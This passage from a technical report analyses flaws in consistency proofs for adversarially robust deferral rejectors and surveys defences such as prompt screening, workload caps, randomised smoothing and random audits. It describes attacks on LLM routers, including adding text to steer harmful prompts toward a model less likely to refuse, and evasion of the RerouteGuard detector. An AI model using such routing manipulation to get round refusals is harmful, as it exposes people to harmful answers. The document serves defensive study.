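The two-stage proof compares the two losses one input at a time. It shows that the surrogate's excess over its minimum is at least $\Psi^u(1)$ times the excess of the adversarial loss. Dividing both sides by $\Psi^u(1)$ gives

$$\text{excess of the adversarial loss}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\Psi^u(1)}\times\text{excess of the surrogate}$$

but the theorem multiplies by $\Psi^u(1)$ instead. With cross-entropy, the constant should be $1/\log 2$, or about 1.44, and the printed one is about 0.69.

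A small example shows that the printed bound is false. Suppose a system has one free expert who is always right and a main model that is always wrong, though no model of its kind could do better. A rejector that always picks the main model by a wide margin has an excess loss of 1 and an excess surrogate loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The printed bound would limit the excess loss to 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48. The corrected bound gives exactly 1.

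The mistake does not affect consistency, since any fixed constant times zero is zero. But the correct bound is about twice as large as the printed one, which matters to anyone using it to calculate a numerical guarantee from a training result. The same constant appears in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, on which this theory builds, and the one-stage deferral paper carries it over.

### Can a convex loss be consistent under attack?

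A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Convex losses are easier to minimise, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores. Several groups had already shown that convex losses have a problem with adversarial attacks, as the following example illustrates.

Suppose that for some kind of input, the main model and a free expert are each right on half the queries, never the same ones, and nothing in the input indicates which one is right. A rejector that picks the same agent throughout the ball is wrong half the time. If a rejector's choice changes somewhere in the ball, an attacker who knows which agent is wrong can make the system fail on every query. The table compares a rejector that keeps the two scores almost equal with one that gives the same agent a lead of 1 throughout the ball. Both surrogates use the worst input in the ball,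 with $\rho=1$ and $u=1$.

| Rejector | Errors under attack | Cross-entropy surrogate | Ramp surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, order changes within the ball | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lead of 1 throughout the ball | 50% | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Cross-entropy is lowest at the tie because equal scores match equal chances. A tie is harmless when nobody tampers with the input, but it is the worst possible answer under attack. The ramp surrogate gives a tied agent the full penalty, so it favours a clear and stable choice.

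Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the adversarial loss with linear classifiers. Calibration is roughly consistency checked one input at a time. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended the negative result to one-layer neural networks and to convex losses evaluated at the worst input in the perturbation ball, as adversarial training usually does. They also showed that calibration isn't enough for consistency and that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent.

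*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) studies two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier. It shows that a surrogate loss can be adversarially calibrated only if a score of zero, which is a tie, does not minimize it when the two classes are equally likely. All the usual convex losses fail this test, as do some popular non-convex ones, such as the sigmoid. Shifting a sigmoid or ramp loss sideways, so that the correct class must lead by a margin, makes it calibrated. Meunier and colleagues could not prove that the shifted losses are also consistent, and left that question open.

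Meunier and colleagues also dispute some of the earlier work by Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues, which counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both classes. They point out that convex losses are inconsistent under this rule even without an attacker. If an input has two equally likely labels, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, which is counted as wrong for either label. They reach the same conclusion about convex losses with a rule that assigns ties to one class, so the main negative result doesn't depend on the dispute.

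The two-stage theorem is compatible with these results. Its ramp isn't convex, and it passes the test because it assigns a high loss to ties. The theorem is also compatible with the finding that no continuous surrogate is always consistent, because it yields consistency only when the gaps vanish, which depends on the data.

The one-stage theorem does conflict with them. Montreuil and colleagues take the key lemma from the two-stage paper, where the proof needs the ramp to be exactly 1 for a trailing agent and exactly 0 for one with a large enough lead, but they replace the ramp with an exponential, $e^{-v/\rho}$, which is never exactly 0. With $u=1$, the setting in their experiments, the surrogate becomes cross-entropy at the worst input again, and the near tie in the table becomes a counterexample in which the surrogate can get arbitrarily close to its minimum while the attack always succeeds.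 A one-stage classifier has at least three actions, but two equally likely labels and a free expert who guesses between them give the same result.

This may be an oversight, since the same paper calls its surrogate non-convex, which is true of the ramp but not of the exponential with $u=1$. Restoring the ramp and correcting the constant makes the classification proof valid.

### The guarantee is for a different loss

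Both defences avoid the ramp in training because it is hard to minimise. SARD replaces it with the smooth loss described in the previous section: ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on how far the agents' leads can shift within the ball. With a large enough penalty, the smooth loss is never below the ramp surrogate, so Montreuil and colleagues substitute it into the theorem:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\ell}(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\ell}+\mathcal{U}_{\ell}\ \le\ \Psi^u(1)\,\big(\mathcal{E}_{\text{smooth}}(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\tilde\Phi}+\mathcal{U}_{\tilde\Phi}\big)+\Delta_0$$

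The bracketed term is now the smooth loss minus the ramp surrogate's minimum. Training can reduce the smooth loss only to its own minimum, which is usually higher than the ramp surrogate's, so a gap usually remains however long training lasts.

In the example with two equally reliable agents, the minimum is 0.69 for the smooth loss and 0.35 for the ramp surrogate. Multiplying the difference by the correct constant, 1.44, gives 0.5. A perfectly trained rejector could therefore have an excess loss of 0.5, and the near tie shows that this can happen. The penalty for unstable scores doesn't prevent it, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two almost equal scores while adding almost nothing to the penalty at any setting.

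The bound can also be too loose to be useful when the rejector performs well. For the costs in the three-agent example, the minimum loss on that input is 5.04 for the smooth loss and 2.18 for the ramp surrogate. The corrected bound then allows an excess of up to 4.1, but the largest possible excess is 2.3, the difference between the sum of all the costs and the cost of expert 1. A rejector with constant scores that minimize the smooth loss would always choose expert 1 and so have no excess, but the bound would not rule out an excess of 2.3.

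The two-stage abstract describes SARD as a convex algorithm built on provably consistent losses. However, the smooth loss is convex and the ramp surrogate is consistent, and neither has both properties. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* mixes the two in the same way when it states its bound for the smooth loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) also presents consistency bounds as the justification for smooth losses of this kind. The one-stage deferral paper makes only the more careful claim that the smooth loss lies above the other surrogate at every input, which makes the smooth loss a reasonable stand-in.

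An upper bound can still be useful when it gets close to zero. In a system with one expert, this is possible if one agent is always right, the other is always wrong, consultation is free and the rejector can tell them apart throughout every ball. Similarly, Meunier and colleagues prove that the usual convex losses for two-class problems are consistent after all if some classifier makes no errors even under attack. The difficulties arise where the best choice is uncertain, which is also where deferral is most useful.

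### The penalty is too small for the proof

Even the upper bound requires a much larger penalty than the experiments used, as mentioned earlier. The reason is that the ramp changes by at most $1/\rho$ for each unit of change in a lead. With $n$ agents there are $n-1$ leads, and the sum of their changes is at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the Euclidean length of the whole shift. The proof therefore requires

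$$\nu \ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{\rho}$$

where $\nu$ is the penalty setting. For CIFAR-100, $\nu$ should be at least 1.73, and it was 0.01.

With a penalty this small, the smooth loss can be far below the quantity it should bound. Suppose one of the four agents scores 5 higher than each of the others on the original image, and an attacker can make all four scores equal. The ramp penalty for that agent is $\log 4$, or 1.39. The smooth version is 0.11, of which 0.02 comes from cross-entropy and 0.09 from the change in those leads. At the required setting, the change alone would contribute 15.

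This mismatch existed before robust training was applied to deferral. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* also uses a default penalty that is too small for its proof, 1 when the proof requires 3 for 10 classes and almost 10 for 100. Montreuil and colleagues say operators typically choose these settings by cross-validation, to balance robustness against performance. That is sensible in practice, because a penalty of 1.73 might flatten the scores so much that the rejector would hardly respond to its input.

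### Overlapping balls

The two-stage paper states that the minimizability gaps vanish if the rejector can be any function. This is true in ordinary classification, because an unrestricted function can give its best answer at each input regardless of its answers elsewhere. An adversarial loss is different because the loss at one input depends on the scores throughout the perturbation ball around it, and neighbouring balls can overlap.

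Suppose two equally common inputs, A and B, have balls that share at least one point. The main model is right only on A, and a free expert is right only on B. For either input alone, some rejector has a loss of zero. But no rejector can choose the main model throughout A's ball and the expert throughout B's, because it must send the shared point to one or the other. An attacker can therefore always cause an error on at least one of the two inputs. The lowest average loss for a single rejector is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5, even with no restrictions on the rejector.

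At a budget of 8/255, the balls around photographs of different objects probably rarely overlap. But in the housing data, if the attacker can shift a house's latitude by about half a degree, as estimated earlier, then two otherwise similar houses up to a degree of latitude apart have overlapping balls. Many such pairs must have a boundary between the experts' regions running between them.

The theorem remains true when a gap is positive, because its inequality has gaps on both sides. For A and B, the surrogate's gap is 0.35, which becomes 0.5 when scaled by the correct constant and exactly cancels the gap in the two-stage loss. The gaps don't always cancel. If a second expert is added who is always right but charges 0.5, the surrogate's gap rises to 0.55 while the gap in the two-stage loss stays at 0.5. The theorem then allows an excess of up to 0.29 even after perfect minimisation of the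 ramp surrogate. The surrogate's minimisers are still optimal in this example, so it shows only that the theorem doesn't establish consistency there.

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* says that the gaps are zero in most common cases. They are zero when some rejector achieves no loss under attack, but neither deferral paper examines whether real deferral data come close to that.

### A consistency theorem is not a certificate

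A certificate guarantees that, for one particular input, no change within the budget can alter the rejector's choice. For the linear rejector in the worked example, the calculation of reachable agents provides such a certificate. At the input (0.5, 0.5), no change of less than 0.15 per feature can take the query away from expert 1. This holds however the operator trained the rejector.

A consistency theorem concerns the average loss over all the data in the limit of perfect training, and it provides no such figure. Real training uses a finite sample, and PGD may miss the worst input in the ball, so the loss the operator sees during training can be lower than the true loss. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* includes a bound that accounts for finite samples when there is no attacker, but neither deferral paper derives one for its adversarial losses.

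A guarantee about average loss also gives weak protection against an attacker who can choose which queries to alter. An average excess loss of 0.05 could mean that every query is slightly worse than it should be, or that one query in twenty is completely open to attack while the rest are safe. An attacker who can tell which queries are open would alter only those. A certificate would let the operator identify the safe queries, though it would not show that they go to the right agent.

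## What can an operator do besides retraining the rejector?

An operator can screen inputs before they reach the rejector, limit how many queries each expert receives, take a vote over noisy copies of each input, and check a random sample of queries with a second agent. Researchers have tested screening against attacks on language-model routers, and have tried workload limits on deferral systems with no attacker present. Nobody appears to have tested noisy voting or audits as defences for a rejector, so the only support for those two is argument and results from other kinds of system.

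### Screening prompts

Shafran and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade a perplexity filter by adding text of ordinary perplexity. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a detector, RerouteGuard, on examples of the attacks and published it in January 2026.

One study classifies attackers by their goal. In cost escalation, the attacker diverts easy prompts to the expensive model, and in quality hijacking, hard prompts to the weak one. In both cases the attacker is typically a middleman who alters other people's prompts. In a safety bypass, a user steers a harmful prompt to whichever model is less likely to refuse it. In the study's tests, the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave harmful answers to 76% of harmful prompts, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. Adding text to the prompts caused the matrix-factorisation router to send Mixtral 92% of the harmful prompts that would otherwise have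 gone to GPT-4o, which raised the system's rate of harmful answers from 43% to 73%.

RerouteGuard is a small language model that reads two prompts at a time and learns to tell whether they are of the same kind (both normal or both altered). The normal prompts in its training data are easy questions, and the altered ones are the same questions with an attacker's text in front. In use, the detector pairs each new prompt with four known normal prompts and blocks it if at least three of the pairs look mismatched. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on single prompts instead of pairs, it flagged more than 85% of normal exam questions and maths problems.

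RerouteGuard was tested on the four RouteLLM routers against three attacks from the earlier router experiments, each of which adds text to the prompt. Shafran and colleagues find the text by score-based search, while Lin and colleagues use either a white-box gradient search or ordinary wording. Without a defence, the added text diverted 86% to 100% of easy prompts to the strong model. With RerouteGuard it diverted none, and detection accuracy was 99% or 100% on every benchmark. A perplexity filter stopped none of the additions in ordinary wording. A majority vote among the four routers did not help either, because the same additions worked on all of them. RerouteGuard takes 9 milliseconds per prompt, less than any of the routers.

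False alarms are a bigger problem than the reported figures suggest. The paper puts the average rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On 11,421 hard but honest prompts, the detector's accuracy was 96%, which presumably means it flagged 4% of them. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and attackers have altered 1,000 of them. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% would then block about 25,000 honest prompts, which would be 96% of all blocked prompts. The operator could send flagged prompts to the weak model instead of blocking them, but then anyone could get the weak model by setting off the detector.

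It is also unclear how well RerouteGuard handles new attacks. The added texts in the test were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training examples. Zhang and colleagues did test attackers who adapt to the detector. A gradient search that also tried to avoid detection succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. A search using only scores never succeeded, but it checked the added text alone, while the detector reads it together with the prompt. A search that checked both might do better.

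All of this evidence is about text. RerouteGuard detects traces of added words, and an image attacked by slightly changing each pixel's value contains none, so an operator of a system that defers on medical images would need a different detector.

### Limiting how many queries each expert receives

Workload limits come from research on human capacity. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert is better than everyone else at everything, an ordinary rejector sends that expert every case. Their system instead collects cases into batches, such as a day's work, and assigns each batch as a whole. It estimates the probability $P_{i,a}$ that decision-maker $a$ would be right on case $i$, and then solves

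$$\max_{A}\ \sum_i \sum_a P_{i,a}\,A_{i,a} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i A_{i,j} = H_j \ \text{ for each expert } j$$

where $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to decision-maker $a$ and 0 otherwise, each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and $H_j$ is expert $j$'s quota. (The paper prints a minimum, but its text describes a maximum.) The operator can change the quotas every day without retraining anything. In simulated bank-fraud reviews with nine synthetic analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other ways of assigning cases. None of the tests included an attacker.

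An example based on the earlier fraud calculation shows how a quota can limit fraud. Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries a day and expert 2 is the best agent for 100 of them. Expert 2 keeps $40 per query after costs. Its partner alters 200 queries a day, which raises expert 2's share of those queries from 10% to 89%. The operator caps expert 2 at 120 queries a day, first come, first served.

| | No attack | Attack, no cap | Attack, cap of 120 |
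|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered queries that reach expert 2 | 80 | 80 | 37 |
| Altered queries that reach expert 2 | 20 | 178 | 83 |
| Expert 2's daily profit | $4,000 | $10,320 | $4,800 |

The cap cuts the extra profit from $6,320 a day to $800. However, if altered and unaltered queries arrive evenly mixed, the cap is reached before half the day's queries have arrived, and 43 of the 80 unaltered queries that need expert 2 have to go elsewhere. A saboteur could do more damage by altering the first 135 queries of the day. About 120 of them would reach expert 2 and use up the cap, so nobody else could consult that expert until the next day. Even if the operator sets no cap, a human expert can handle only a limited number of queries a day.

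Assigning the whole batch at once might make this worse. The solver gives expert 2's places to the cases where expert 2 has the largest predicted advantage, and a targeted attack inflates that prediction, so altered queries could fill all 120 places. But the version above gives each expert an exact number of cases, not a maximum, so a dishonest expert can't gain volume. The drawback is that the operator has to send experts their full quota even on days when few cases need them.

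Limiting how many deferrals each customer can cause would protect honest customers better. If no customer could use more than 5 of expert 2's 120 places, an attacker would need 24 accounts to fill them. A limit works well against a single clinic or software supplier, but badly where new accounts are free. Curl's maintainers ran into the same problem when they tried banning people.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed quota with a rule that depends on the expert's queue. The system defers a query only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of deferring, which includes the delay to later queries. Unlike a fixed consultation cost, this cost rises as the queue grows, so the system defers only queries on which the model is less reliable. Under a flood of diverted queries, the rule would keep the remaining places for the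 queries on which the model seems least reliable. An attacker who can lower the model's confidence would still get those places, and once the queue is full, the system has to use the model's answer for every new query. Saketos and colleagues tested the rule on mathematical and medical questions, again without an attacker.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* limits expert queries only during training, so it doesn't cap how many queries an expert receives once the system is in use. It asks at most one expert about each training example, whereas the standard method asks all of them, and it reached similar accuracy with fewer than 40% as many expert queries. This could help an operator who has to retrain after an attack, because collecting new training data would take fewer queries. But it also gives each recorded answer more weight. With ten experts and a 20% chance of asking the one selected,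 that weight is 50, so someone who could corrupt a few chosen answers would have more influence than under the standard method.

### Voting over noisy copies

Montreuil and colleagues tested SARD only with PGD, so a stronger attack might defeat it. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their theorem holds for any classifier, so it also covers a rejector, with agents in place of classes.

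The operator adds random noise to the input many times, runs the rejector on each noisy copy, and sends the query to the agent that wins most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. If the most common agent wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the vote has the same winner for every altered input within a Euclidean distance of

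$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1. The guarantee holds because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of it still overlaps the original distribution.

Take the linear rejector from the worked example, at the input (0.5, 0.5), with $\sigma=0.25$. Expert 1 wins on about 79% of noisy copies and expert 2 on about 21%, while the main model almost never wins. The radius is

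$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(0.81+0.81) \approx 0.20$$

This is also the distance at which the two experts' scores become equal without any noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a linear rule with two options, smoothing changes no decisions and the formula gives the true distance. Smoothing therefore provides a proof in this example but no extra protection. The earlier attack, which changed both features by 0.16, has a Euclidean length of 0.23, so it lies outside the radius and still succeeds.

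The operator has to estimate the probabilities for a neural network because they can't be computed exactly. If the rejector assigns 792 of 1,000 noisy copies to expert 1, that expert's true share is at least about 75% with 99.9% confidence. Using 75% for expert 1 and the remaining 25% for the runner-up reduces the certified radius to 0.17.

Image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel value, which is hard for a Euclidean guarantee to cover. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. To certify that distance with $\sigma=0.5$, the rejector would have to choose the same agent on more than 99.97% of noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2. They also had to train their classifiers on noisy images. An operator would probably have to retrain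 the rejector in the same way, though this takes much less computation than SARD's separate attack search for each agent.

The number of copies makes smoothing slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. That delay is tolerable before a five-minute consultation with a specialist. But RouteLLM's largest router takes 0.21 seconds per prompt, so even a vote over 100 copies would take 21 seconds unless the copies ran in parallel. An operator who wants a working defence without certificates may need less, since *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) found that much smaller settings than certification requires were enough to defeat leading black-box attacks on classifiers.

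Smoothing also gives an attacker a new way to attack the system. When the vote is close, Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns no answer, and they note that an attacker can force this by moving the input to where the vote is nearly tied. A deferral system must still send the query somewhere, and if undecided queries go to a human, the attacker can overload that person by producing ties. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and Maag, 2024) derives a radius within which a classifier keeps its answer and stays confident. In a system that defers whenever it is uncertain, this guarantee would rule out forced deferrals within that radius, but it does not cover a choice among several experts.

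Because the noise is random, an attacker can also repeat the same query until it gets a different result. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that a smoothed classifier's accuracy kept falling as the attacker repeated the query, even when each vote used 100 noisy copies. A customer could likewise resubmit a prompt until the expensive model answered. The operator can remove this advantage by using the same noise every time.

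There seems to be no published test of smoothing on a rejector that chooses among separate agents. The nearest work is *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which smooths the internal routers of mixture-of-experts language models. The noise hides random words, and the certified radius is measured in changed words. In one model, which picks 4 of 60 internal experts at each layer, no input could be certified to keep the same four experts. When the choice only had to stay within a pool of 12, *CertMoE* certified 64 of 100 test sentences, and attacks broke 6% of those certificates. Ordinary smoothing of the model's answers certified 94%, but attacks broke a third of those certificates.

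A constant in the word-hiding bound is a likelier cause of those failures than the changing choice of experts, which Wang and colleagues blame. These methods estimate the constant from samples, although the proof requires its worst-case value. Switching experts internally would not invalidate a sound smoothing guarantee, which holds for any function. The failure to certify identical experts is also a weak guide to deferral, since a rejector makes one choice among a few agents, not dozens of choices among 60. A more basic obstacle for language-model routers is that the radius covers replaced words, while the attacks on routers add words.

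### Checking a random sample

When a system uses its own model's answer, the operator often never learns whether it was right. Saketos and colleagues show that a deferral rule can become too optimistic about the model because it stops deferring the queries that would reveal the model's mistakes. Checking a random sample of the model's answers would provide the missing feedback. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each expert randomly selected cases, to evaluate the experts fairly and to collect data for retraining, but they did not propose this as a defense against attacks or test it.

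Random cases would also make retraining safer, because neither the router nor an attacker who steers it can influence which queries a random sample contains. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that a router trained on its own past decisions gets fewer and fewer examples that could correct a mistaken preference, and that none of the systems it reviews addresses this problem.

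To detect misrouting, an operator could also send a random sample of queries to a second agent and count how often that agent would have had a lower cost. The cost should include fees, because a needless deferral may add a fee without causing an error.

Suppose that expert 2 normally receives 100 queries a day and that a second agent would have cost less on 10 of them. Expert 2's partner now alters only 20 queries a day, which brings expert 2 about 16 extra. The daily number varies by about 10, so 116 queries would not look unusual on any one day. After nine days the increase would be obvious, but it could also come from a change in honest demand. The operator can use the second agent to distinguish an attack from such a change. If the second agent would have cost less on all the diverted queries, the misrouting rate among expert 2's queries rises from 10% to about 22%. The table shows the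 chance of detecting this rise if the operator sets the alarm to a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Queries checked | Misrouted queries that trigger the alarm | Chance of noticing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 30% |
| 50 | 11 | 56% |
| 100 | 18 | 86% |
| 200 | 31 | 99% |

Sampling separately from each expert's queries is far more efficient than sampling from all queries together, especially for experts who charge high fees. Across all 1,000 daily queries, the same attack raises the misrouting rate from 10% to at most 11.6%, so the operator would need about 4,800 checks for a 90% chance of noticing it.

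For a normal misrouting rate $p_0$ and a rate under attack $p_1$, the approximate sample size for a 90% chance of detection is

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.33\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it, which favours a patient attacker. If the operator checks a tenth of expert 2's queries, collecting 100 checks takes about nine days, and the partners earn about $5,700 in that time. If the partners divert only 4 queries a day, the operator needs about 1,100 checks, which take three and a half months to collect, and the partners earn about $16,500.

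The operator should pick the audit sample after the first agent has answered, because a dishonest expert could otherwise take more care over the cases it knows are under review. The second agent should work from the original input where possible, because an altered image could mislead it too. At $20 a check, catching the slower scheme costs about $21,500. That is still worth paying if each of the roughly 400 diverted queries costs the operator the $240 estimated earlier, for a total loss of almost $100,000.
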